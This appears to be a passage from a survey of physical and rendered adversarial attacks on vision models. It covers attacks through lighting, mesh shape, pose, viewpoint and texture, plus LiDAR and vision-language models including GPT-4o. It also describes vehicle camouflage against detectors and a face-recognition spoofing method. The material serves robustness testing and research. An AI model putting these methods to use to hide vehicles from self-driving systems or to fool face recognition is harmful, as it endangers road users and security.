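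Distance from the starting scene is also a poor measure of how likely a scene is. Moving a parked car by half a metre may leave it in its parking space or put it through a wall. To constrain likelihood directly, a tester would have to estimate p(Φ), how often each scene occurs, from data such as recorded traffic, and add −λ · log p(Φ) to the loss. The weight λ sets how strongly the search avoids rare scenes.

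### Light

Spherical harmonics limit lighting even without a norm-ball, because a finite number of coefficients can describe only fairly smooth patterns of light. Liu and colleagues argued that this filters out unrealistic lighting. They cited earlier work showing that the lowest degrees can render matt objects with about 1% error in pixel brightness. But that result holds only because matt surfaces blur light, and real light can have sharp features, such as the sun's small, bright disc.

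Smooth light can also be physically impossible. The light arriving from direction ω is

u(ω) = Σ U_lm · Y_lm(ω)

Suppose the constant coefficient is 0.1 and all the others are zero, so the light is 0.1 × 0.282 = 0.028 from every direction. The search then raises one degree-1 coefficient from 0 to 0.1, which the norm-ball allows. This adds 0.049 · cos θ, where θ is the angle from that harmonic's axis. In the direction opposite the axis, the light becomes 0.028 − 0.049 = −0.021, and no lamp can produce negative light. A program can prevent this by checking many directions and penalising negative values. It may also have to link the colour channels, because separate coefficients for red, green and blue allow the light on a car to be green from one side and purple from the other.

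The skylight model that Liu and colleagues used for outdoor scenes is much stricter, with three parameters instead of 147 coefficients. They still found adversarial skies, but with more difficulty. With so few parameters, a tester can cover the whole range fairly evenly in 1,620 renderings by combining 36 compass directions, 9 heights of the sun and 5 levels of haze. If none of them fools the victim model, an adversarial sky is unlikely to exist except in a narrow gap between the tested settings. The skylight model still allows a midday sun in the north over London, so the tester has to restrict the sun's path to suit the place and date.

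### Shape

Moving mesh corners independently tends to produce a rough, spiky surface. Xiao and colleagues discouraged this by adding λ · L_smooth to the attack loss, where

L_smooth = Σ_i Σ_{q∈N(i)} ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖²

Δv_i is the displacement of corner i, and N(i) is the set of corners connected to it. If one corner rises by 0.002 while its six neighbours stay in place, the penalty is 12 × 0.002² = 0.000048, because the sum counts each pair twice. If the neighbours rise by the same amount, these terms are zero.

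This is a form of Laplacian smoothing. The ordinary version pulls each corner towards the average position of its neighbours, which also rounds off the object's original edges. Xiao and colleagues compared displacements instead of positions, so the edge of an aeroplane's wing stayed sharp as long as the corners around it moved together.

Even with a penalty, the search may accept a rough surface if it lowers the attack loss enough. Xiao and colleagues chose λ by binary search, with five rounds of 1,000 steps each. They also used the penalty to report how far the altered shape was from the original. This measure is zero for an object that has slid a metre sideways, because all its corners have the same displacement.

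The Chamfer distance does detect a shift of the whole object. For two sets of surface points P and Q, a common version is

CD(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} min_{q∈Q} ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} min_{p∈P} ‖q − p‖²

The Chamfer distance finds the nearest point in the other set for every point and averages the squared distances, so a single spike can have little effect on it. On a flat panel with 1,000 points, one altered point that sticks out by 0.1 adds 0.1²/1,000 = 0.00001 to the term for the altered panel. Raising the entire panel by 0.004 adds more, 0.000016. The Chamfer distance also ignores how the points are connected, so a surface could pass through itself without increasing the distance much.

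A 3D printer needs a watertight mesh, one with no holes, so that its software can distinguish the object's inside from its outside. Moving the corners of a closed mesh doesn't open holes, but it can make surfaces cross. If a wing is 1 millimetre thick and the search pushes each side in by 0.6 millimetres, the two sides pass through each other, which a single rendering may not reveal. According to *RenderBender*, some attacks obtain a printable mesh with marching cubes, a method that divides space into small cubes and builds a new surface along the boundary between inside and outside. The new mesh may still have walls too thin to print, or the printed object may not stand up.

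### Surface colour

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring points of a texture. *RenderBender* gives the formula

TV(x) = Σ_ij √((x_{i,j+1} − x_ij)² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_ij)²)

On a texture of 100 by 100 points, a chessboard of single black and white points has a total variation of about 14,000, compared with 100 for a texture that is black on the left half and white on the right. The total variation penalty therefore favours large patches, which a printer can reproduce and a distant camera can resolve. It doesn't restrict their colour, so the patches can still be garish.

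Total variation also misses some seams. A flat texture file has to be cut somewhere to wrap around a solid object, so two points that touch on the car may lie far apart in the file. Xiao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to the rendered image instead. They also squared the differences without taking the square root. This makes the penalty for a jump from black to white ten times as large between two adjacent pixels as when the change is spread over ten equal steps, so it favours gradual blends. Total variation penalises both equally.

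The non-printability score compares a colour p̂ in the texture with a list P of colours that the printer can produce:

NPS(p̂) = Π_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

The score is zero if p̂ matches any colour on the list. For a printer that produces greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Multiplying the distances works poorly for long lists. If p̂ is 0.5 away from each of 30 printable colours, the score is 0.5³⁰, or about one billionth, even though the printer can't produce any colour close to p̂. Using only the distance to the nearest printable colour avoids this problem.

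Albedo has a physical limit as well. A surface that gives off no light of its own can't reflect more than it receives, so albedo must lie between 0 and 1. If the light on a car door is 0.5 and an attack requires a brightness of 0.6, the paint would need an albedo of 1.2, which is impossible. Real materials have a narrower range, because black ink reflects some light and white paper absorbs some. An attacker can stay within the range by writing the albedo as

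ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min) · sigmoid(w)

and searching over w, which can take any value. This requires a scene model that stores albedo separately from light, as Lou and colleagues' R-PGA does.

Another option is to reduce the number of colours the search can choose. *Tex3D* gives each mesh corner one colour and blends the three corner colours across each triangle:

colour = w_a · c_a + w_b · c_b + w_c · c_c

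The weights add up to one, and each is larger near its own corner. A mesh with 5,000 corners has 15,000 colour values, compared with about 3.1 million for a texture of 1,024 by 1,024 points. The paper uses this method to help the attack transfer to other models, because optimising every texture point tends to produce irregular patterns that fit one victim model too closely. The blending also makes the pattern smoother, although a mesh with very small triangles still allows fine detail. If the blended colours replace an object's texture, they erase any lettering finer than the triangles, and people may notice a bottle without a readable label.

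*Tex3D* also limits how far colours may move from the original. Its naturalness-constrained setting allows changes of up to 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, and penalises the mean squared difference between the altered and clean versions. These constraints weakened the attack only slightly. The paper describes the changes as nearly imperceptible, which is a strong claim, since the limit would let a mid-grey object turn light grey in some places and dark grey in others.

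### Learned priors and matching the surroundings

Total variation can't distinguish a rust stain from a random brown blotch. A network trained on pictures of real things may do better. In the usual arrangement, an image generator G turns an input z into a texture, and the search changes z instead of the texture itself:

minimise over z: E_c[L(f(r(G(z), c)))] + λ‖z‖²

The second term keeps z close to the inputs the generator was trained on, where the generator's output is most likely to look natural. G can be a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. *RenderBender* lists FPA, an attack that generates vehicle textures with a diffusion model, and describes it as adapting better to the environment.

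A generator can also produce textures that are natural but misleading. It might lower the loss by painting a lifelike dog on a car door. If a classifier then labels the image "dog", that label is not obviously wrong.

An attack can also aim to match its surroundings. *VFACamou* (2026) adds a loss that pulls a camouflage texture towards the colours and lighting of the real environment. The paper measures the effect partly by histogram intersection, which sorts colours into bins and adds up the overlap:

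similarity = Σ_b min(h_b, g_b)

Here h_b and g_b are the shares of the texture and the surroundings that fall into bin b. The textures matched their environment more closely when the loss was added. But the measure ignores how the colours are arranged. By this measure, a texture that is half green and half brown perfectly matches woodland with the same colour split, whether the texture shows leaves or a chessboard. The match may also disappear when the object moves, since a car painted for a gravel yard will look strange on a motorway.

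Attack papers tend to report that such restrictions weaken the attacks only slightly. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), for example, concludes that its vehicle camouflage still performed well under a stricter naturalness limit. Whether people find the results natural has to be tested separately, with human viewers.

### Measuring what people would notice

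LPIPS is an automatic substitute for human judgement. It passes two images through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal features differ. Jain and colleagues turned the LPIPS distance d between an altered image x and its original x* into a realism score:

realism(x) = 1 − d(x, x*)/d_max

For their gradient attacks on VGG-16, the average distance ranged from 0.22 for aeroplanes to 0.60 for buses, and they concluded that the images were realistic. However, objects they had merely posed at random over a wide range of rotations had similar distances, 0.29 for aeroplanes and 0.67 for buses. A bus seen from another angle is just as realistic, even though its image has changed a great deal. LPIPS measures resemblance to the starting image, which matters only if someone can compare the two. *Tex3D* had lower LPIPS distances than an attack with flat patches, but that is a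 low standard because flat patches are conspicuous.

Xiao and colleagues showed people each image for two seconds and asked them to choose between the object's true class and the class the attacker wanted. The 49 participants chose the true class in 99.29% of 3,820 judgements. (The reported numbers are inconsistent, because the study allowed at most 50 trials per person, or 2,450 in total.) Xiao and colleagues took the result as evidence that their changes were subtle, but they had asked participants what the object was, not whether it looked odd. People will still choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle" when the aeroplane has a badly dented wing.

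Jain and colleagues asked 30 people to name the object in 15 altered images each and to rate how realistic the changes looked with the original image beside them. Participants named the object correctly 98% of the time and gave the changes an average realism rating of 6.35 out of 10. Jain and colleagues regarded this as support for the realism of their images. The rating is hard to interpret without knowing how people would rate a harmless rotation of the same object, but the gap between the two results suggests that people can recognise an object easily and still find the change somewhat unnatural.

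*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested naturalness more directly. Participants saw a real photograph with three edited versions of the vehicle and picked the version that looked most natural in the scene. The versions came from the full method and from variants with parts of the loss removed, so style differences between unrelated attacks could not distort the comparison. Participants consistently preferred the full method, which is good evidence that those parts of the loss improved naturalness. The result doesn't show that the best version would go unnoticed, because participants had to choose one even if all three looked strange.

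To test whether a scene is unremarkable, researchers would show people a mix of altered and unaltered scenes and ask them to report anything unusual, without telling them what to look for. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that whether people can detect a change depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look for it. The results would therefore differ between a driver passing a parked van and a guard inspecting it.

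### Do changes need to be small?

Many of these constraints assume that an adversarial change should be small or hidden. Gilmer and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with imperceptible changes, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want to watch and will put up with odd cropping. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers accepted that a subtle change may stay undetected for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't make one work can still make an obvious one.

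They also criticised pixel distance as a measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it usually produces a large pixel distance because many pixel values change. Liu and colleagues cited this work when they proposed parametric norm-balls, which tie each change to light or shape. However, the objection to requiring small changes applies equally to scene parameters. Someone with a spray can has no reason to stay within a fixed distance of a car's original colour. Physics and manufacturing limit every attacker who works on a real object, but how inconspicuous the change must be depends on who is watching.

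A tester, by contrast, limits changes so that the correct answer stays known. Without it, the tester can't count failures, and an automatic search may produce thousands of images that nobody has labelled. Gilmer and colleagues described how a norm-ball helps. If an image shows a cat, images close enough to it should also show a cat, so the same label applies. They added that it is hard to evaluate a model automatically on inputs outside these small regions.

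A renderer makes the correct label easier to establish, because the program records which objects it placed in the scene. But a bus may be almost completely dark, hidden behind a wall or visible only from underneath, and then a person couldn't identify it from the image either. A reshaped jaguar may also stop looking like a jaguar. A wrong answer in such cases is poor evidence of a fault in the victim model, so the tester needs scenes whose correct answer is beyond dispute. The study in *MeshAdv* shows that people could still tell which of the two classes was right after the changes, though not that they failed to notice them.

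Allowing only small changes to a scene is one way to keep the correct label clear, but it can be needlessly strict. A bus is still a bus after a full repaint or a quarter turn, so the tester will miss failures that occur in ordinary traffic. The tester could instead allow larger changes, show the resulting scenes to several people and discard any scene whose label they disagree on.

| Constraint | Meaning served | What it fails to exclude |
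|---|---|---|
| Parametric norm-ball | Unremarkable, if the limit is small | Impossible light, collisions, rare scenes |
| Spherical harmonic lighting | None fully; removes very fine patterns of light | Negative light, strange colours |
| Three-parameter skylight | Physically possible; partly likely to occur | Sun positions wrong for the place or date |
| Laplacian smoothing of displacements | Unremarkable; helps manufacture | Large smooth distortions, shifts of the whole object |
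| Chamfer distance | Unremarkable | Isolated spikes, surfaces that cross |
| Watertight mesh | Possible to manufacture | Thin walls, odd or unstable shapes |
| Total variation | Possible to manufacture | Large garish patches, seams |
| Non-printability score | Possible to manufacture | Conspicuous patterns in printable colours |
| Colours per mesh corner | Possible to manufacture; partly unremarkable | Fine patterns on dense meshes, lost lettering |
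| Albedo limits | Physically possible | Any pattern within the allowed range |
| Learned prior | Unremarkable | Lifelike pictures of the wrong object |
| Colour matching | Unremarkable in one setting | Odd arrangements of matching colours |
| LPIPS limit | Unremarkable beside the original | Small changes that look wrong to people |
| People name the object | None; confirms the correct answer | Changes that are obvious but leave the object recognisable |
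| People pick the most natural version | Unremarkable, relative to the alternatives | A best version that still looks strange |

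## Attacks through shape, lighting and pose

How hard a scene is to attack depends largely on which parameters the attacker can change. A mesh may have tens of thousands of vertices, each affecting only a few pixels. Lighting may take only a few numbers to describe, but each affects almost every pixel. An object's pose has only six parameters. Most experiments on these parameters date from 2017 to 2022, and newer models have replaced the classifiers they attacked. The reported success rates are therefore out of date, but the reasons some parameters are easier to attack than others still apply.

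### Normals, light and material

In 2017, Zeng and colleagues tried to fool two classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34, by altering surface normals, light and material separately. They used the same 233 images as in their pixel attacks. Their learned rendering network took as input one normal per pixel, a panoramic map of the light's intensity and a few numbers describing the material. Each attack ran for up to 120 small steps, and no pixel could change by more than 18 on a scale of 0 to 255.

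| Parameters changed | AlexNet fooled | ResNet-34 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Light | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Normals, light and material together | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The few successful attacks on light and material also changed the image more than pixel attacks did. On ResNet-34, the average pixel change was about 6 times as large for light and about 11 times as large for material.

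Normals were the easiest to attack because tilting one brightens or darkens a single pixel without changing the others. Light and material can't be adjusted pixel by pixel. The images measured 448 by 448 pixels, and each normal consists of two angles, so the attacker controlled about 400,000 numbers, compared with about 600,000 in a pixel attack.

Changing the normals independently makes shape look easier to attack than it is, because the normals of a real surface depend on one another. A walk around a small square on a surface must end at the height where it began. If an attack tilts the four sides so that each climbs 1 millimetre, the walk ends 4 millimetres above its start, which is impossible on a real surface. Zeng and colleagues' attack did not rule out such combinations, and Xiao and colleagues objected that it might produce implausible shapes.

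The renderer could reproduce only 8 of the pixel attacks on AlexNet, even with 400,000 numbers for the normals, probably in part because Zeng and colleagues' light map stored brightness but no colour. Tilting a normal therefore mostly raises or lowers a pixel's red, green and blue values together, whereas the pixel attack raised or lowered each value separately. If those directions were independent, all three would agree in only a quarter of the pixels. Matching the attack in the rest would require changing the object's surface colour.

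The low success rates for light and material may understate the risk. On ResNet-34, the lighting attack reached the limit of 18 at an average of 1.6 pixels per image, and the material attack never reached it. The search therefore used up its steps while almost all pixels were still below the limit. Zeng and colleagues had chosen small steps to avoid reaching the limit, so larger steps or a longer search might have fooled the classifiers more often.

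Attacks through Blender were harder still, because the attacker could adjust only 14 parameters. They succeeded on 14 of 102 images for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34, while pixel attacks succeeded on 99 and 102, respectively.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked a system that answers written questions about rendered scenes of simple objects. Changes to normals caused a wrong answer in 83.7% of cases, changes to light in 48.7% and changes to material in 8.3%. Some answers made no sense, such as "no" to a question about an object's shape. With Blender, many attacks worked mainly by changing the colour of the object being asked about, which could have changed the correct answer too. Zeng and colleagues inspected the images and concluded that the colour changes were too small to do this.

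### Why light carries over to new views and shape does not

Liu and colleagues (2018) attacked the classifier ResNet-101 without limiting the change to each pixel. New lighting changed the classifier's top label for a T-shirt from "T-shirt", with 86% confidence, to "miniskirt", with 28%. "T-shirt" still received 21%. The mistakes were more confident in the examples with altered shapes, where the classifier labelled a turtle an assault rifle with 87% confidence and a banana a slug with 91%.

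To see whether the attacks transferred, Liu and colleagues showed 5,000 of these adversarial scenes to four other classifiers:

| Attack | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 81.2% | 78.6% | 65.0% | 43.5% |
| Shape | 70.3% | 71.1% | 58.9% | 40.1% |

Lighting attacks transferred better than shape attacks to every network. But DenseNet, the most accurate of the four, was also the hardest to fool, so some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar renderings. Determining how much the attack contributed would require the four classifiers' error rates on the unaltered scenes.

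The gap between the lighting and shape attacks was much larger when the camera moved. Liu and colleagues took 500 views of an object that the classifier had labelled correctly, optimised each attack on a few of them and tested it on the rest. With one view used for optimisation, the lighting attack succeeded on 29.4% of views and the shape attack on 0.6%. With five, the rates were 64.2% and 3.6%. The paper also describes the test as covering all 500 views, in which case the five views used for optimisation could account for 1 of the 3.6 percentage points.

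The renderer's assumptions help explain the difference. On a matt surface, a patch in shadow looks equally dark from every direction. A lighting attack can produce only broad areas of light and dark, which remain recognisable when the camera moves. A shape attack can produce a fine pattern of tilted triangles that lines up with the pixels of one camera. From another angle, the pattern stretches, shifts to different pixels and partly disappears behind the object. The far side of the object has no pattern because triangles that the camera can't see receive no gradient, whereas light falls on both sides.

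The number of parameters matters too. Of the 147 lighting numbers, only the 27 for degrees 0 to 2 have much effect on a matt surface. With so few, the search can hardly tailor the lighting to each of the five views, so it has to find lighting that works for all of them. A mesh with 10,000 corners has 30,000 coordinates, enough for the search to tailor the shape to each view, so the shape attack overfits to the views used for optimisation.

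### Bending a mesh

Xiao and colleagues' *MeshAdv* (2019) changed an object's shape by moving the corners of its mesh, which could go in any direction. The objects had a uniform surface colour, so a classifier had to recognise them by shape and shading. The tests covered 7 classes, including aeroplanes, chairs and bottles, with 72 combinations of camera and light for each class. Xiao and colleagues tried to get every rendering classified as each of the other 6 classes, which makes 3,024 attacks per classifier. All of the attacks on DenseNet succeeded, as did 99.8% of those on Inception-v3 and 98.6% of those on Inception-v3 with the hardest target class.

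The search moved corners the most where the surface was sharply curved and close to the camera, such as along the edges of an aeroplane. Xiao and colleagues explained that moving a corner there strongly changes the surface normals, and therefore the shading. This suggests that other objects have weak spots in similar places, and that a smooth panel has fewer places where a small dent has a large effect.

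Each of these attacks worked for one fixed camera. In a further test, Xiao and colleagues optimised shapes for 5, 10 or 15 camera directions and tested them from 20 new directions in the same range:

| Directions used in the search | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Using more directions raised the success rate, but not enough to make up for a wider range. Five directions across 15° are about 3° apart, 10 across 35° are 3.5° apart and 15 across 60° are 4° apart. Although the spacing was similar, the success rate fell from 67% to 58% to 48%. As the range widens, one shape has to fool the classifier from views that have less in common.

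With five directions, even the widest range gave 28%, far above Liu and colleagues' 3.6%. Xiao and colleagues also had a harder task, since only one particular wrong label counted as success. However, their cameras stayed within 60°, while Liu and colleagues may have sampled views from all around the object. Xiao and colleagues also used a smoothness penalty instead of a fixed limit on how far a corner could move. Both studies found that shape attacks weaken when the view changes, but they differ on how quickly.

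*MeshAdv* also attacked the detector YOLOv3 by altering one object to hide another. It minimized the highest probability that any box assigned to the hidden object's class, so that no box would report that class. In a rendered room, Xiao and colleagues put a model of a rabbit on a desk and changed its shape until YOLOv3 missed the table. A different shape made the detector miss everything in the room. In an outdoor photograph, an altered object hid a dog or a bicycle. These demonstrations covered only a few scenes and gave no success rate, but they show that whether a detector finds one object can depend on the shape of another. Inspecting only the missing object may therefore not reveal the cause.

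Added geometry can also make a network misjudge how a scene is moving. *RenderBender* describes an attack called Distracting Downpour that adds simulated rain or snow to a video. The particles move consistently through the 3D scene from frame to frame, and the attack searches for particle positions that cause this error.

### Shape attacks on laser scanners

Many self-driving systems also use LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It produces a point cloud, a list of the 3D positions where the pulses hit something. Searching for an attack on LiDAR in the same way requires a differentiable model of the scanner in place of the camera's renderer.

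Suppose a beam leaves the scanner at position o in the direction d and hits a triangle with normal n and a corner at v. The distance it travels is

t = n · (v − o) / (n · d)

If the triangle faces the scanner and moves 0.1 metres closer, t falls by 0.1 metres. The formula is smooth, so the search can use its derivative to find how each corner affects the measured distance. But if the triangle moves sideways out of the beam, the beam may hit a wall 10 metres behind it, and t jumps. As with the outline of an object in a camera image, the derivative inside the triangle does not account for this jump.

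A second kind of jump can occur after the scan. A detector may divide space into cells and count the points in each one. Suppose two cells meet at x = 1.00 metres and a point lies at x = 0.98. The left cell counts 1 and the right cell counts 0. If the point moves 1 centimetre to the right, nothing changes, so the derivative is zero. A soft count gives the left cell a share of the point:

share = sigmoid((1.00 − x) / 0.05)

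This share falls from 0.60 to 0.55 when the point moves, so the attacker can work out which way to push it. According to *RenderBender*, the 2019 attack LiDAR-Adv combined a differentiable scanner model with broadly similar smoothing of features that had no useful derivative. The attacked detector still uses whole counts, so the attacker has to check the finished shape using whole counts too.

Paint that fools a camera mostly leaves distances unchanged, so a system with both sensors may still detect the object. An attacker can instead look for one shape that fools both:

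minimise over V and T: L_camera(f_camera(r_camera(V, T))) + w · L_lidar(f_lidar(r_lidar(V)))

V is the set of corner positions, T is the surface colour, and w is the weight of the LiDAR loss. Both sensors' data come from the same mesh, so the search adds their gradients for V. If the camera gradient moves a corner out and the LiDAR gradient moves it in, the two partly cancel. T appears only in the first term, so the search can adjust it for the camera alone.

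*RenderBender* describes two attacks from 2021 on systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. Both altered an object's point cloud and converted it to a textured mesh. Tu and colleagues kept the object within a box of fixed size and approximated the scene's lighting to make the object look more realistic. Abdelfattah and colleagues also optimised the colour at each mesh corner, which made YOLOv3 detect fewer objects in a cascaded system, where later stages process only what earlier ones pass on. Fooling the camera's detector may therefore be enough to make such a system miss an object that the LiDAR measured correctly.

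Some newer models read a point cloud directly and answer questions about it in words. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) targets such models, including PointLLM and GPT4Point. They are differentiable from the raw points to the written answer, so a gradient attack needs no smoothed grid. But an attack that moves the points freely, without a model of the scanner, has the same weakness as a pixel attack, because it may put points where no laser beam could have produced them.

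### Poses that a classifier does not recognise

Unlike shape attacks, pose attacks leave the object itself unchanged. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 that looked best, 20 vehicles and 10 other street objects. They first checked that the classifier Inception-v3 could recognise the renderings. It correctly labelled 83.2% of ordinary views, compared with 77.5% of the ImageNet photographs used to test such classifiers.

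They then repeated the test with the objects at random positions and orientations. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right only 3.09% of the time, which is the source of the often-quoted figure that it misclassifies 97% of the pose space. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. The mistakes were usually less confident than the correct answers, with a typical confidence of 0.21 compared with 0.41. The confident mistakes alone covered 797 labels.

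The 97% figure depends heavily on how the poses were sampled. Every rotation angle was equally likely, so only about 0.6% of the random rotations left a vehicle within 10 degrees of level in both pitch and roll. Almost all the others showed it steeply tilted or overturned. Many of the poses also placed the vehicle far from the camera, where it covers few pixels. The figure means that the classifier had learned to recognise vehicles in a few common poses but not in the rest, so it could still perform well on ordinary traffic.

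Small rotations could also cause mistakes. Starting from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, Alcorn and colleagues found failures after changes as small as 10.3° in yaw, 8.0° in pitch and 9.2° in roll. A car parked on a hill can be 8° from level. But the starting poses came from the random sample and some were strange, so a bus photographed from the front on a flat road may tolerate a larger turn.

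Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50. These rates need to be compared with how often each network fails on random poses. If ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of random poses, it would fail on about that share of these poses even without a shared weakness. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different images, failed on 75.5% of them, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

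Brightness made little difference when Alcorn and colleagues repeated the test in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, accuracy in the best and worst light differed by 2.3 percentage points. But accuracy was only about 3%, so it could not fall much further. The lamp also always shone straight down, and the test did not measure the effect of light chosen by an attacker.

### Regions of bad viewpoints

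Dong and colleagues' ViewFool (2022) keeps the object still and moves the camera. They tested it on 100 artist-made 3D objects, each captured as a NeRF from 100 images. The classifiers ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 were about 80% accurate across the viewpoints used for capture. The search could put the camera anywhere around the object within limits on height and distance, which kept the object recognisable to people.

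Turning the camera around the object caused more mistakes than shifting it. On ResNet-50, viewpoints from the optimised region caused mistakes in 55% of cases when only the camera's position could change, 84% when only its rotation could change and 89% when both could. ViT-B/16 was slightly more robust, with mistakes in 82% of cases when both could change.

The entropy term, which keeps the region of bad viewpoints wide, weakened the attack only slightly. Adding it increased the typical variation in the camera's compass direction within the region from 4.6° to 21.6°, while the success rate across the region fell from 92% to 89%. At the centre of the region, the success rate rose from 96% to 98%, and on renderings of the original 3D models it rose from 87% to 91%. This supports Dong and colleagues' argument that a wide region makes the search less dependent on flaws in the NeRF.

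The method also worked on objects that Dong and colleagues scanned with a phone. ResNet-50 mislabelled 81% to 100% of video frames for seven of the eight objects, but it recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame. This fits Alcorn and colleagues' finding that Inception-v3 was much more accurate on ball-like objects. An orange looks much the same from every side, so the search can't find an unfamiliar view of it.

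To compare classifiers, Dong and colleagues used ViewFool to build a test set, ImageNet-V. It contains 100 images of each of the 100 objects, all from viewpoints that ViewFool found by attacking ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested were 70 to 80% accurate on ordinary views, but on ImageNet-V even the best, a large vision transformer, scored only 49.9%. Larger models in the same family usually did better. Classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks did not do well, which is further evidence that robustness to pixel changes is different from robustness to viewpoint.

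ImageNet-V is more useful for ranking classifiers than for estimating how often they fail. Its viewpoints are a worst case for ResNet-50, so the scores are weak evidence of how classifiers perform on views that occur by chance. The selection may also favour classifiers that make different mistakes from ResNet-50. All the objects appear on a white background, which isolates the effect of the viewpoint but removes context, such as a road or kitchen, that might help a classifier identify the object. The set covers at most 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

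A camera search can instead aim to produce a confident match to the wrong person. *RenderBender* describes a 2023 attack that reconstructs a 3D face from the data a face-recognition system stores about someone. The attack then searches for the camera rotation that makes the system most likely to accept the face as that person's.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model relates images to text, for example by answering questions about a photograph. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on objects in unusual poses. Its method, AdvDreamer, needs only one photograph. It cuts out the main object, fills in the background behind it and uses a network to reconstruct the object in 3D. It then rotates, shifts or resizes the object and uses an image generator to blend it back into the scene with suitable shadows.

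The loss comes from the part of the model that compares images with text. For each label, AdvDreamer computes how similar the image is to the phrase "a photo of a" followed by that label, and turns the similarities into probabilities. It then searches for poses that make the correct label improbable, treating the image pipeline as a black box. At each step, it samples poses from a distribution, keeps the 10 with the highest loss, and moves the distribution towards the 5 of these that look most natural. The search takes 15 steps and about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

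A separate network scores how natural each image looks. The printed formula gives this score the wrong sign, which would reward unnatural images. This is probably a misprint, because the images averaged 2.52 for realism with the network and 1.60 without it, on what appears to be a five-point scale.

Ruan and colleagues measured the percentage of correct answers under four conditions. The last two columns show the average over 10 poses from the final distribution and the result for the pose at its centre.

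| Model and task | Original photograph | Random poses | Adversarial poses, average | Adversarial pose at centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (149 million parameters), naming the object | 98.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
| OpenCLIP (2.5 billion parameters), naming the object | 96.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 18.7 |
| BLIP-2 (4.1 billion parameters), naming the object | 81.0 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 15.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6, answering questions | 71.2 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 46.9 |
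| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

A model 17 times as large was no more robust, at least within the OpenCLIP family. Random poses alone caused much of the damage. GPT-4o lost 19.1 percentage points on them and only another 6.0 at the centre of the optimised distribution. The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's internals, so they optimised the poses against CLIP, an older image encoder, and relied on the poses transferring to GPT-4o. A search against GPT-4o itself might have found more damaging poses.

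In the random-pose results, the object was turned, but a network also filled in its hidden side and a generator redrew the scene. Measuring how much of GPT-4o's 19.1-point drop came from the pose requires a further control, in which the image passes through the whole pipeline but the object keeps its original pose.

Ruan and colleagues recreated the adversarial poses with 12 real objects and filmed them, which gave 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 100% for natural poses, 0% for the generated images and 51.3% for the video frames. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 83.3%, 25.0% and 33.6%, respectively. Pose alone therefore causes serious failures, but for OpenCLIP, about half of the drop disappeared when a real camera replaced the generator. Some of that difference may also come from small errors in recreating the poses.

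Six other image-text models were 65% to 95% accurate on the original photographs, but 28% to 34% accurate on poses found with OpenCLIP. Ruan and colleagues suggested that the models share this weakness because image collections rarely show objects in such poses. Alcorn and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, but neither group tested it by measuring the poses in the training data.

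The researchers also assembled MM3DTBench, a set of 215 difficult images, from AdvDreamer's output and the recreated poses. Most of the 13 models they tested scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%. Claude 3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024 and have since had successors, so these scores don't show how current models would perform. A high score on these images wouldn't prove that a newer model is robust to pose, because it may fail on different poses. A tester would have to run the search again, against the new model or a close substitute.

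## Attacks through surface colour

Most attacks on scene parameters change an object's texture but not its shape, its position or the lighting. *RenderBender* attributes this partly to history, since the first adversarial examples were flat images and a texture is a flat image wrapped around an object. Texture also suits gradient search and manufacture better than the other parameters do. The best-developed texture attack is vehicle camouflage, an optimised texture that covers a car so that object detectors miss it.

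### Why texture suits an attacker

New paint doesn't move an outline or a shadow, so its gradient needs no boundary term. If the surface is matt and the light, object and camera stay fixed, the brightness of pixel p is a weighted sum of the texture's points:

I_p = s_p · Σ_k w_pk · t_k

Here t_k is the colour of texture point k, w_pk is the share of the pixel that this point fills, and s_p is the light reaching that part of the surface. The derivative with respect to t_k is s_p · w_pk, whatever the current colours are. If s_p is 0.5 and four texture points fill the pixel equally, each has a derivative of 0.125, so brightening one of them by 0.2 brightens the pixel by exactly 0.025. The effect of moving a lamp is less predictable because the derivative changes as the lamp moves. In a colour attack, the victim model's output still depends on the pixels in a complicated way, but the renderer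 adds little difficulty.

The millions of values in a texture also help an attack work from different viewpoints. A drone sees mainly the roof of a car, and a following driver sees mainly the back. The search can therefore handle the two views partly separately by colouring different panels, whereas a lighting attack has to use the same few parameters for both.

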